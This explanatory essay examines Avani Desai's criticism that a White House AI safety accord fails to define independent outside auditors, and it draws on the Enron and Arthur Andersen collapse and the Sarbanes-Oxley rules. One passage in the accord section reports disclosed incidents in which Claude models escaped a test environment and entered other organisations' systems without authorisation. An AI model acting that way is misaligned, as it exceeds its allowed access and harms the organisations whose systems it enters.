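# Who Audits the AI Auditors? Avani Desai's Criticism of the White House AI Accord

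## What Avani Desai argued in Fortune

On 6 November 2026 the business magazine Fortune published an article by Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses other companies' cybersecurity and technology. In a recent agreement with the White House, leading AI developers promised to bring in outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the agreement has an important gap because nobody settled who counts as an outside auditor.

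The agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The companies promised to monitor the risks of their models, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether those controls work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Since signing, the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

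The phrase "giant loophole" comes from Fortune's headline. In the text, Desai writes of a "critical gap", which fits her argument better. A loophole lets someone escape an obligation, but Desai worries that a developer could fully meet its obligation under the accord and still leave outsiders with little information. She also calls the accord an encouraging development for an industry in which companies have mostly evaluated their own technology.

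There was a similar omission in July 2023, when the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight of commercial systems, but Fortune (2023) reported at the time that the commitments gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both the 2023 commitments and the later accord.

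### The terms

Desai moves between "auditors", "evaluators" and "assessors", and the words cover different jobs.

An audit checks a company's claims or controls against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. A control is a procedure or technical safeguard meant to prevent, detect or correct a problem, such as a rule that two people must approve a model's release or a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. An auditor might check whether the company ran the tests its own policy requires and whether anybody acted on the results. An evaluation is technical testing of the AI model itself to find out what it can do, what it tends to do and what somebody can make it do. For example, an evaluator might spend a week trying to get a model to write working malware.

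Certification and accreditation are easy to confuse. A garage certifies a car when it states that the car is fit for the road. An authority accredits the garage when it recognises the garage as competent and impartial enough to do inspections. In the same way, an outside body can certify that an AI company or system meets a standard, and an accreditation body can confirm that the certifier is competent and impartial.

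An auditor is independent if it has no financial, personal or working ties that could bias its judgment. An audit's scope is the systems, risks and period it covers. If the scope is very narrow, readers may learn almost nothing from a clean report, even if everything in it is true.

Work of this sort is generally called assurance. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the word to accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation, which in the case of AI is trustworthiness. Much of Desai's argument concerns the communicating: what a customer or regulator can safely conclude from someone else's report.

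### How two developers could keep the same promise

Desai writes that the accord does not define who qualifies to conduct an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She concludes that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour and objectivity, and that businesses and regulators would then not know how much to trust either.

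Two hypothetical companies illustrate this step. Company A hires a firm with which it has no other business, lets the firm test its models and read its internal incident records, and asks about every severe risk named in its own safety policy. Company B hires the consultants who wrote its safety procedures and asks them to confirm, from documents, that the procedures exist. Both companies can truthfully announce that an outside auditor has assessed their controls, but Company B's audit cost less, took less time and was unlikely to produce bad news.

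Without common definitions, developers can buy weak audits, but they don't have to. A developer that cares about its reputation might well choose Company A's arrangement and publish the details. But the extra expense earns it trust only if outsiders can tell its report from Company B's, and without common definitions they would have to work that out from whatever each developer chose to disclose. This seems to be the strongest part of Desai's case, and it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

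### The firm that reviews its own work

Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm agrees to a narrow scope, performs its tests and issues a favourable report. Desai writes that the firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it also helped design those controls. She adds that if major risks fall outside the scope, customers might mistake the limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system.

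If a firm helped design the controls it audits, it can't report that one fails without telling the client, who paid for both the design and the audit, that its own earlier advice was poor. This can affect the result even if nobody lies, because the firm may look less hard at the parts it remembers getting right.

Rules about conflicts of interest don't address narrow scope, which would be a problem even if the firm had no prior relationship with the developer. A scrupulous assessor asked only whether staff need two passwords to reach the files that hold a trained model will answer only that. It helps if the report prominently states what the assessor did not examine, as Desai asks. She writes that an executive choosing an AI vendor needs to know who the assessors were, whether their expertise suited the job, and which safeguards they looked at or left out.

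There is some evidence that people read certificates in the way Desai fears. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, by Thinks Strategy and Insight and published by the UK government, found that for most participants, knowing that an AI product had a certificate was enough to build trust, without further information. They did want the issuing organisation to be independent and expert, though it is hard to see how someone who looks no further than the certificate would find out whether it was. The finding is only suggestive for the corporate buyers Desai has in mind, because the participants were members of the public. Corporate buyers have more reason to read the small print and sometimes employ people to do so.

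### The finding that the developer disputes

Desai thinks the real test comes when an assessment finds something the developer would rather not hear. In her example, an evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity vulnerability in a frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day), and the developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow its scope. Desai argues that the evaluator must be free to stick to the evidence and describe the risk clearly. The developer must then decide whether the problem calls for more testing, a correction or limits on the model's release.

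Under the accord, internal teams are to address the risks that come to light, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the responses. Both rely on what the evaluator wrote down. If an evaluator gives in a little and changes "an outsider could take over this system" to "access management could be improved", the internal team may make a small repair and the committee may record it. Both would have followed the procedure, but the vulnerability would remain. Desai argues that without an assessment that accurately captures the original risk, even a well-defined process for fixing problems can fall short.

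A developer can put pressure on an evaluator without threatening it, because both know that the developer pays the bill and will decide next year whether to hire the same firm again. Desai recommends disclosing the relationship, which would make the public aware of this pressure but wouldn't remove it.

Developers will sometimes be right, because testers can misread results and a developer usually knows its own system better than an outside evaluator does. A workable rule would have to allow for this, perhaps by letting the evaluator publish the finding alongside the developer's objection. Desai wants to prevent developers from winning disagreements just because they are the evaluator's client.

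### Two kinds of expertise

Desai divides the skills needed for this work between two professions. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, which capabilities are emerging and how attacks happen. Assurance professionals have experience examining governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. She argues that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

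A model tester or an accountant working alone could miss serious problems. The tester could accurately report that a model refuses dangerous requests without learning that the company lets some customers switch the refusals off. An accountant could confirm that the company followed its testing procedure but not realise that the tests were too easy. Responsible AI Institute's *Demystifying the AI Assurance Landscape* similarly argues that technical evaluations have become more popular among researchers, but that their current limitations mean someone also has to assess the organisation around the system, the system's whole life cycle and its suppliers. The accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC have a new joint offering that combines the work of testers and accountants. Desai counts this as progress, but adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results if the people applying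 them lack expertise or independence.

Desai's demand for expertise, however, conflicts with her demand for independence. *Ecosystem Requirements*, published by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), cites one AI company's remark that talent in red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) is concentrated inside private AI labs, which reduces the capacity for independent evaluation. The company is an interested party, but its claim is plausible. If it is right, a strict rule against past ties would shut out many of the people who know frontier models best, while a loose one would let people judge their former colleagues. For some years, few people may have both the expertise and the independence Desai asks for.

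### What Desai proposes

Desai puts her remedies to the companies that signed the accord, which she says have an opportunity to establish clearer expectations. She asks for:

- minimum qualifications for assessors;
- defined criteria and openly explained methods;
- disclosure of relevant commercial relationships before work begins, with a record of how the assessor manages any conflicts;
- independent review of the quality of the assessor's own work, with accreditation "where appropriate" as another check on competence and impartiality;
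- reports that state their scope, limitations and material findings clearly enough for boards, regulators and customers to use;
- standards that smaller developers can afford to meet, with expectations matched to the risks.

She also wants assessors to have access to sufficient evidence and the freedom to report unfavourable findings. Without enough evidence, an assessor who met every qualification on the list could still have little to examine.

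Desai's proposals are milder than they may first appear. She asks for conflicts of interest to be disclosed and managed, but she doesn't call for a ban on auditors reviewing controls they helped design, although her own example would be a natural case for one. If the signatories set the expectations, the companies being audited will write the qualifications for their own auditors. They might do it well, but they would also have an obvious reason to keep the requirements lenient.

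Desai also warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. The accord covers six very large companies that can easily afford an audit, so the warning matters only if the same expectations spread to smaller firms. That could well happen, for instance if corporate customers begin to ask every AI vendor for the report that the big developers can show. But every item on Desai's list adds working hours, which raises the cost, and matching expectations to risk still leaves open who decides which small developers are risky.

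### Schellman's interest in the answer

Fortune states above the article that Schellman, the firm Desai heads, "provides the accredited AI assurance services this piece discusses", and Desai says so in the article too. Her firm therefore sells the kind of service she argues the country needs more of, which is assurance from qualified, preferably accredited, firms.

A sceptic could argue that Desai's proposal would benefit her own firm, Schellman. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* reports that demand for independent assurance is currently low among deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use. It attributes this to unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what independent assurance can offer, concern about exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks of emerging systems. Clearer expectations of the kind Desai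 wants would remove one of these obstacles and probably bring firms like hers more work. They could also favour established firms, which have already paid for their accreditations and quality procedures, over small groups of skilled model testers, who may lack the money or patience for them. Desai's rules would bind Schellman too, but firms that already follow such rules would find it easiest to comply.

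Readers can check Desai's argument without trusting her, because the accord's text is public and they can see whether it defines who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts. The reasoning in her examples holds whoever presents it. People outside the audit business have reached similar conclusions. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Wheeler (2026) explained how the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

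Older proposals make similar recommendations, although they predate the accord and so can't confirm anyone's reading of it. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a plan that the researcher Deborah Raji presented in November 2021 for an independent board to certify auditors, set audit standards and oversee the audits. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2022) called for mandatory, independent and standardised audits of companies whose algorithms have significant legal effects on people. Government agencies, or private firms accredited through a process the agencies had specified, would carry out the audits.

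Auditing by government agencies would solve much of the problem Desai describes without creating any work for Schellman. The objection from self-interest has little force against her claim that something is missing, but it has more force against her proposed remedy. A reader can accept that the gap exists and still wonder whether the best remedy is a larger role for the existing assurance profession, on terms that the signatories would set.

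### A second auditor makes the case

Three days after Desai's article, Federal News Network published *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm. Its full title continues, "The White House Accord needs rules for people like me." A-LIGN's page *Patrick Sullivan* lists him as vice president of strategy and innovation. The firm's services include SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over security and related matters, and work on ISO 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Sullivan therefore has much the same commercial interest as Desai, and their agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

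Sullivan argues that a credible audit market protects the public and also protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Desai leaves this second benefit aside and argues mainly from the position of the person who reads the report.

A careful audit costs more than a lax one because it takes more hours from more expensive people, and it is also more likely to produce unwelcome findings. If a developer only needs to show that it hired an auditor, and outsiders can't tell a thorough report from a thin one, the developer has reason to choose the lax firm. Careful firms then lose business until they lower their standards or leave the market. Low prices don't always mean poor work, and a developer with demanding customers may pay for quality anyway. But where Sullivan's worry holds, individual auditors won't keep up good practice for long on their own. An audit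 firm that adopted all of Desai's remedies alone would raise its own costs while its rivals' costs stayed the same. The undercutting argument is self-interested, but it gives a reason for common rules that Desai's appeal to the signatories lacks.

### Six questions

Supervisors of company accounts, issuers of security certificates and lawmakers in Illinois and New York City have all faced a version of this problem. Desai's and Sullivan's complaints can be summarized as six questions that any outside audit system has to answer.

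1. Who may audit? Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of large AI developers, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objected that the law describes a profession that does not exist.
2. Which ties disqualify an auditor? Having designed the controls is Desai's example. Consulting contracts, shares in the developer and a recent job there are other candidates.
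3. Who chooses the auditor, and who pays? The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, uses "second-party" for audits by contracted vendors, whether the vendor is a large consultancy such as PwC or Deloitte or a small independent venture. An auditor that a developer hires under the accord would fall into that class.
4. What evidence does the auditor see? MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports the view of AVERI, an organisation that launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.
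5. Who reads the result? It could be the developer's board, a regulator, customers or everyone. NTIA notes that outside testers who have to sign nondisclosure agreements can share less of what they find with the public.
6. Who checks the auditor? Desai wants independent quality review. A government inspector, an accreditation body or a rival firm could supply it, and each of them would need somebody to pay for the work and some power to act on a bad result.

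## What the White House accord says about outside auditors

The accord is two pages long, and signatures fill one of them, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. That leaves about a page for everything the companies promised, which is too little for detailed rules on outside auditors. The few words about them still matter because they are the only terms on the subject that all six companies signed.

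The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news-agency account that follows the text closely. Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order he signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

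Six executives signed for their companies: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. xAI is now the AI division of SpaceX, which is why later White House statements list SpaceX instead. Trump also signed, but the accord leaves all four layers of oversight to the companies and people they hire, with no role for the government.

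### The four layers

Each company promises to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models (roughly, what they can do and whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways.
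2. An internal team with the authority to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which hears from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

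Mascellino connects the accord's words about hacking with recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. An outside auditor could examine how a company seals off its test environment, try to break out of it, and read the logs to see whether staff noticed earlier escapes. Whether an auditor hired under the accord would do any of this depends on its contract with the developer.

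The internal team and the outside auditor do nearly the same job, checking whether the controls work as intended. A good internal team would often do it better because it knows the systems and is there every day. The main reason to use an outside auditor as well is its independence, since it has less reason to please the company. If nobody defines independence, the company can't be held to it.

### "Independent external auditor or evaluator"

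These five words are nearly all the accord has on who may do the work.

The word "external" rules out the developer's own staff. The accord also uses "independent", which should add a further requirement, but doesn't define it. A consultancy that earns half its income from one developer is external to that developer. So is a firm whose founders left the developer last spring and still own shares in it, and so is the firm in Desai's example, which helped design the controls it later assessed. Most people would hesitate to call any of these firms independent, but a developer that hired one could still claim to have kept its promise.

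The word "independent" appears again in Webindia123's account, in which companies "partner with" the auditor to carry out "independent assessments". Perhaps this means that the auditor should plan the work and reach its conclusions without direction from the developer, which would be a valuable rule, or the word may be repeated only for emphasis. "Partner with" may just be a friendlier way to write "hire", but it is an odd verb here because auditors are expected to keep some distance from the companies they audit.

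The accord's wording is "auditor or evaluator", so an evaluator who spent two weeks attacking a model could satisfy it, and so could an accounting firm that read documents and interviewed staff without testing a model. Desai thinks a thorough assessment needs both kinds of expertise. There is a decent argument for the loose wording, since a rule that admitted only one profession would exclude good people from the other. Requiring an "auditor and evaluator" would also have avoided that, but it would have meant paying a second firm.

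The choice also determines which professional rules bind the outsider. Accountants in the United States who issue formal assurance reports must follow their profession's rules on independence, whoever hires them. If a signatory commissions that kind of report, the gap Desai describes will be smaller in practice than in the accord's text. Model evaluators have no comparable profession, so any rules they follow are ones they have adopted themselves. Some may well have strict rules, but the accord doesn't require a developer to look for an evaluator that does.

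### Whose intentions count

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This presumably means as the developer intended, since the developer designs the controls.

Auditors usually distinguish between the design of a control (would it be adequate if it worked?) and its operation (does it work?). The accord plainly covers operation, but it covers design only by implication, if at all. Suppose a developer builds a filter and expects it to catch eight in ten requests for help with a chemical weapon. If the auditor sends a thousand such requests and the filter catches about eight hundred, the auditor can truthfully report that the control operates as intended. Nobody outside the company has the job of deciding whether eight in ten is good enough.

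An ambitious auditor could try to assess the design of the controls by citing the companies' promise of "robust internal controls", quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A filter that lets through two hundred requests in a thousand doesn't seem robust. The developer could reply that the auditor's job is to check how the controls operate, and that the company will judge robustness itself. Since the developer writes the contract, it would probably win that argument before the audit started.

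The accord is stronger on scope than Desai's criticism might suggest. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unauthorised hacking, and it covers both training and deployment. A developer would struggle to present a narrow check, such as one of staff passwords, as an assessment of all these areas. But the accord doesn't specify how many models an auditor must examine, how much testing each control needs, or how often audits must be repeated. It also lets a company use a single auditor for subjects as different as chemistry and network security, though few firms are strong in both.

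Several other things are missing from the four layers altogether:

- There are no minimum qualifications for an auditor and no rules on conflicts of interest, fees or repeat contracts. Desai is right about this.
- There is no right of access to models, staff, incident records or anything else. An auditor sees what its contract lets it see.
- No report has to become public. The signatories write that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the only stated recipient of the auditor's findings is a committee of the developer's own board. Outsiders would have to take confidence from the knowledge that a report exists.
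- Nothing happens to a company that hires a poor auditor, or none.
- Nobody checks the auditor's work.

It helps that the auditor reports to the board committee, because the auditor can then raise problems without going through the executives whose decisions it may be criticising. Corporate audit committees exist partly for the same reason. The accord would have been stronger if it had also required the committee to choose the auditor and set the fee. Without that requirement, the head of the team being audited could do both.

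### Where the missing rules could come from

Two passages in the accord leave room for more detail. In one, the companies agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They could use these meetings to agree on who counts as a qualified auditor, what ties are unacceptable and what a report must contain. Nothing obliges them to discuss the subject, and the accord doesn't guarantee auditors, customers or regulators a place at the meetings. As six of the largest customers for AI audits, the companies would also need to be careful about deciding together which audit firms are acceptable, since agreements among big buyers on whom to exclude can raise problems under competition law. Adopting criteria written by an outside body would be legally safer.

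The other passage concerns legislation. The signatories write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and add that they are committed to the steps whether or not anybody requires them. This is more tentative about regulation than the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) three years earlier, which companies intended to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". No federal law of that kind followed the 2023 commitments.

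If Congress wrote the accord into law, it would also have to define "independent external auditor or evaluator", or tell an agency to do so, to answer Desai's criticism. Some of the bills now in Congress try to do this. If lawmakers only copied the accord's sentence about auditors into a statute, developers would be legally required to hire one but could still decide for themselves what the term meant.

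### The argument over voluntary promises

The administration presents the accord as an alternative to regulation. Mascellino reported that Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

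The best argument for this approach is probably speed. The companies signed at the end of September and later agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. Congress rarely passes a law in three months, and one that prescribed particular tests could be out of date by the time it took effect. A voluntary promise is also easy to revise, which helps because first attempts are often badly written.

The companies' promise in the accord to use outside auditors weakens another argument for self-policing, that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to supervise. Developers do know things about their models that nobody else knows. But the promise is worthless if outsiders can't understand the models well enough to assess the controls on them. If a hired auditor can learn enough to do the job, a government inspector with the same access presumably could too. The obstacles are access and skilled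 staff, and a government could obtain both if it were willing to legislate for access and pay for staff.

The companies describe the accord as a way to earn trust. Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, and said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies can fairly claim that the accord goes further than the promises of July 2023, when they committed to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", as O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press. A company could meet that commitment by having an expert test a product once before launch. The accord adds an outside check on whether the company's safeguards work, and a board committee that must be told the result.

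Critics reply that nobody can enforce the accord. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes in its subheading that the pact names no auditors and isn't legally binding. A Newsweek commentary argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI, according to a summary by Newsroom America. Some people who generally dislike regulation also have doubts. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

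Microsoft, which is not among the six signatories, has asked for considerably more. *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for combining companies' own evaluations, "independent assessment by qualified third parties" and government testing, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. For the most advanced models, Microsoft wants the government testing to be compulsory before release. Microsoft competes with several of the signatories and might not mind seeing them slowed down, although the rules it proposes could also apply to its own models. The accord lacks the word "qualified", though adding it would help only if somebody then decided what the qualifications were.

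The accord has no enforcement of its own, as critics say, but the companies are not entirely free to ignore it. American consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a signatory that announced an audit and never commissioned one could get into legal trouble. The law wouldn't help against a weak audit, because a developer could hire a friendly firm for a narrow review and describe the arrangement accurately without deceiving anyone. For Desai's purposes, then, it is a bigger problem that the promise is vague than that it is voluntary.

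### The deadlines announced on 3 December

The accord included no dates, but the White House supplied some on 3 December, after the six companies met with the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which is responsible for the rules on auditors of public companies, so he will have seen detailed rules on auditor independence.

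Stan lists what each company has now committed to do. By 31 December 2026 it will:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 it will:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

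None of the five commitments defines a qualified auditor, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A developer could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 30 December and not receive the first report until 2028. The list also uses "external auditor" where the accord uses "independent external auditor or evaluator". This is probably shorthand rather than a change in the terms, but it doesn't clarify what "independent" means.

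The order of the deadlines is slightly strange, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls being audited. In early January, some of the criteria for the audit may not exist. The auditor could spend the month learning how the company works, which would be harmless and probably useful. But with the standards due in four weeks, the company might well ask the auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be assessing controls against standards it had helped draft, which is close to the conflict Desai warns about. Any signatory could prevent this, without waiting for the others, by adding a contract clause that bars its auditor from giving this kind of advice.

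The minimum standards are also internal, so each company will write its own, and the six companies' auditors might each use a different set. A customer who wanted to compare the results would need to see the standards, which the companies have promised to have in place but not to publish. If the board committee meets in January as planned, it will probably have no audit report to read, so its first review of compliance will most likely rely on what the company's own staff tell it.

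The accord doesn't name any auditors, and the December commitments don't require the companies to name theirs. Under those commitments, a company must announce only its roadmap for technical controls. It could hire an auditor on time without disclosing the name. Outsiders would then be unable to look up the auditor's other business with the company, let alone judge whether the auditor was competent. Publishing the name would be the easiest improvement for the six companies to make, since it would take one sentence on a website.

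### Could a federal agency write the rules?

If the companies don't define what makes an auditor qualified, the government could. An obvious candidate is CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models. Its staff have the sort of technical knowledge needed to write a standard for AI auditors.

The government is gaining experience in evaluating AI models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Officials said the agreements were renegotiated versions of Biden-era ones. People who have tested models from several developers would have a fair idea of how much access an auditor needs and how long a serious evaluation takes.

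However, the Associated Press has reported that CAISSI's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. Federal agencies routinely work with the White House, and closer contact might give a small technical centre more influence. But the president signed the accord alongside the companies and has a political interest in its success. An office that wanted good news could push for a definition of "auditor" that every signatory's chosen firm would meet, or it could create difficulties for a company that had fallen out of favour. An informal arrangement makes either kind of pressure harder to detect, because it may leave no written instruction for Congress or a journalist to find. None of this shows that CAISSI has altered a result. But a body that decides who is independent enough to audit AI companies would need to be visibly independent itself, and informal reporting to the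 White House makes its independence harder to believe.

The administration has also been secretive about a related voluntary framework for government reviews of advanced models, which Trump ordered in June and officials finished by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details on the day officials were due to brief them. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release it.

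There can be good reasons to keep parts of a testing framework secret. Publishing the questions that a model must refuse to answer would help developers train for the test, and might also help people who mean harm. Publishing rules about auditors, such as the degrees they need or the shares they may not own, carries neither risk. Customers would need to read those rules before they could rely on a report from anyone who claimed to meet them.

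## How auditors of company accounts are kept independent

Desai names financial reporting as one of the fields in which the assurance profession spent decades establishing standards for competence, independence and quality. Congress wrote many of the current US rules on auditors' independence in 2002, after the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed.

### The client pays

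A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange must publish accounts and have an outside accounting firm audit them. The audit is mainly for investors, who can't inspect the books themselves. Thousands of scattered investors can't easily hire an accountant together, so the company hires and pays one on their behalf. The auditor's customer is therefore the company it is supposed to check, and an auditor who insists on an unwelcome correction may lose next year's fee.

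Many accounting disagreements are about estimates, such as how much of what customers owe will be paid. An auditor can accept the more optimistic of two defensible estimates without feeling dishonest. Fees for other work add to the pressure to do so. If a firm earns $1 million from auditing a client and $5 million from advising it, a dispute over the accounts puts $6 million at risk.

An audit firm also has a reputation to protect, since nobody will pay for the signature of a firm known to sign false accounts. But a client can leave this year, while any damage to the firm's reputation comes later.

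### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the country. U.S. Senate investigators reported in July 2002 that Enron had paid it about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Consulting fees had overtaken auditing fees the year before.

Some of the consulting fees were for designing transactions that Andersen then audited. Enron used off-the-books entities called the Raptors to offset losses on its investments. A real hedge passes a risk to somebody else, but the Raptors held little except Enron's own shares and contracts for more of them. If Enron's share price fell far enough, the Raptors couldn't pay and Enron bore the losses. Andersen charged about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors. In 2001 it concluded that the method it had advocated for them broke accounting rules, and the correction cut shareholders'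 equity by $1.2 billion. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

Enron's directors had mostly seen the closeness as an advantage, and the company called the arrangement "an integrated audit". Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee, said Enron benefited from having Andersen help design its most complex transactions from the start. The committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year and never saw a problem. When a senator asked, Jaedicke said he had never known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, and that auditors who did "would not last very long".

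Andersen had doubts about Enron but kept them from the board. At a meeting in February 2001, its staff discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief. According to Fox News (2015), they decided that the firm could manage the risks of keeping the client and estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request. Enron's directors told the Senate investigators that they hadn't known. Desai worries about auditors being pressured to soften a finding, and Bass's removal went further than that.

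The fees don't prove that money influenced Andersen's judgment. Its accountants may have convinced themselves that the Raptors were acceptable, as people often do with their own designs. The reason made little difference to investors. Andersen had vouched for accounts that overstated Enron's earnings by $586 million over nearly five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen’s Reputation in Shreds*, and it admitted shredding documents after regulators began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm in 2002, and it gave up its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then rivals had bought most of the business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

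### What Congress changed

The U.S. Congress, in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, left companies to pay their own auditors. It changed who does the hiring, what else the auditor may sell and who checks the work. These are the main rules on independence:

- Section 201 bans an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company while it audits that company. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing or installing financial information systems, valuing assets, running the company's internal audit and doing management's job.
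- Under section 202, the board's audit committee must approve any other service in advance, including tax advice.
- Section 203 requires the partner who leads the audit, and the partner who reviews it, to leave the client after five years. The firm can stay, since Congress only ordered a study of whether firms should rotate too.
- Section 206 imposes a waiting period. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.
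- Section 301 gives the audit committee direct responsibility for appointing the auditor, setting its pay, overseeing its work and settling its disagreements with management. The committee's members may not take consulting fees from the company.
- Section 303 makes it unlawful for directors and executives to coerce or mislead the auditor.

Several of these rules address problems that occurred at Enron. Lord Wakeham, the one director who told investigators he had worried that Andersen might be too close to management, was receiving $6,000 a month from Enron for consulting. Section 301 would have made him choose between those fees and a seat on the audit committee.

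Enron also shows that having a committee isn't enough. Its audit committee met the auditor at board meetings, asked once a year about its independence and accepted the answer. None of the members investigators interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. The accord doesn't even give its board committees the powers over hiring and fees that section 301 grants.

### Desai's example under the accounting rules

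If the safety controls in Desai's example were financial systems at a listed company, section 201 would forbid the same firm from designing and auditing them at the same time. The firm would have to give up one of the contracts, even if it disclosed the relationship and carefully documented how it managed the conflict.

This is stricter than the disclosure Desai asks for, and Enron is a good argument for being stricter. Its directors knew that Andersen both advised and audited the company, and several dismissed the importance of Andersen's fees. Disclosure works only if the recipient is willing to act on it, and a client that likes its auditor is usually unwilling to do so.

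Copying Section 201's ban for AI might not be enough, because it covers services sold at the same time as the audit. A firm could finish designing a developer's controls in June and begin auditing them in September. A waiting period of a year or two would prevent that. The rule would also have to distinguish advice from criticism, which can overlap. An auditor who reports that nobody reads the logs of a model's activity is in effect advising the developer to have someone read them. Financial auditors face the same difficulty. They may point out a weakness but may not build the remedy.

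The ban is also easier to comply with in accounting because the field has several large firms. A company that uses Deloitte for its audit can hire KPMG to install its software. AI developers have fewer qualified firms to choose from. That may change if AI auditing becomes a steady business, but a rule written for 2027 would have to allow for the current shortage.

### The board that inspects the auditors

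Sarbanes-Oxley also created a body to check the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises this non-profit corporation and appoints the board's five members. Exactly two of them must be current or former certified accountants, and all five work full-time and may not share in an audit firm's profits. Most of the board's money comes from fees on listed companies, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects the way those firms depend on their clients.

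A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. In its application, the firm must list its clients and what each pays for auditing and for other services, and agree to hand over documents and testify when the PCAOB asks. It must also keep its working papers for at least seven years and have a second qualified person approve each audit report. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or take away its registration.

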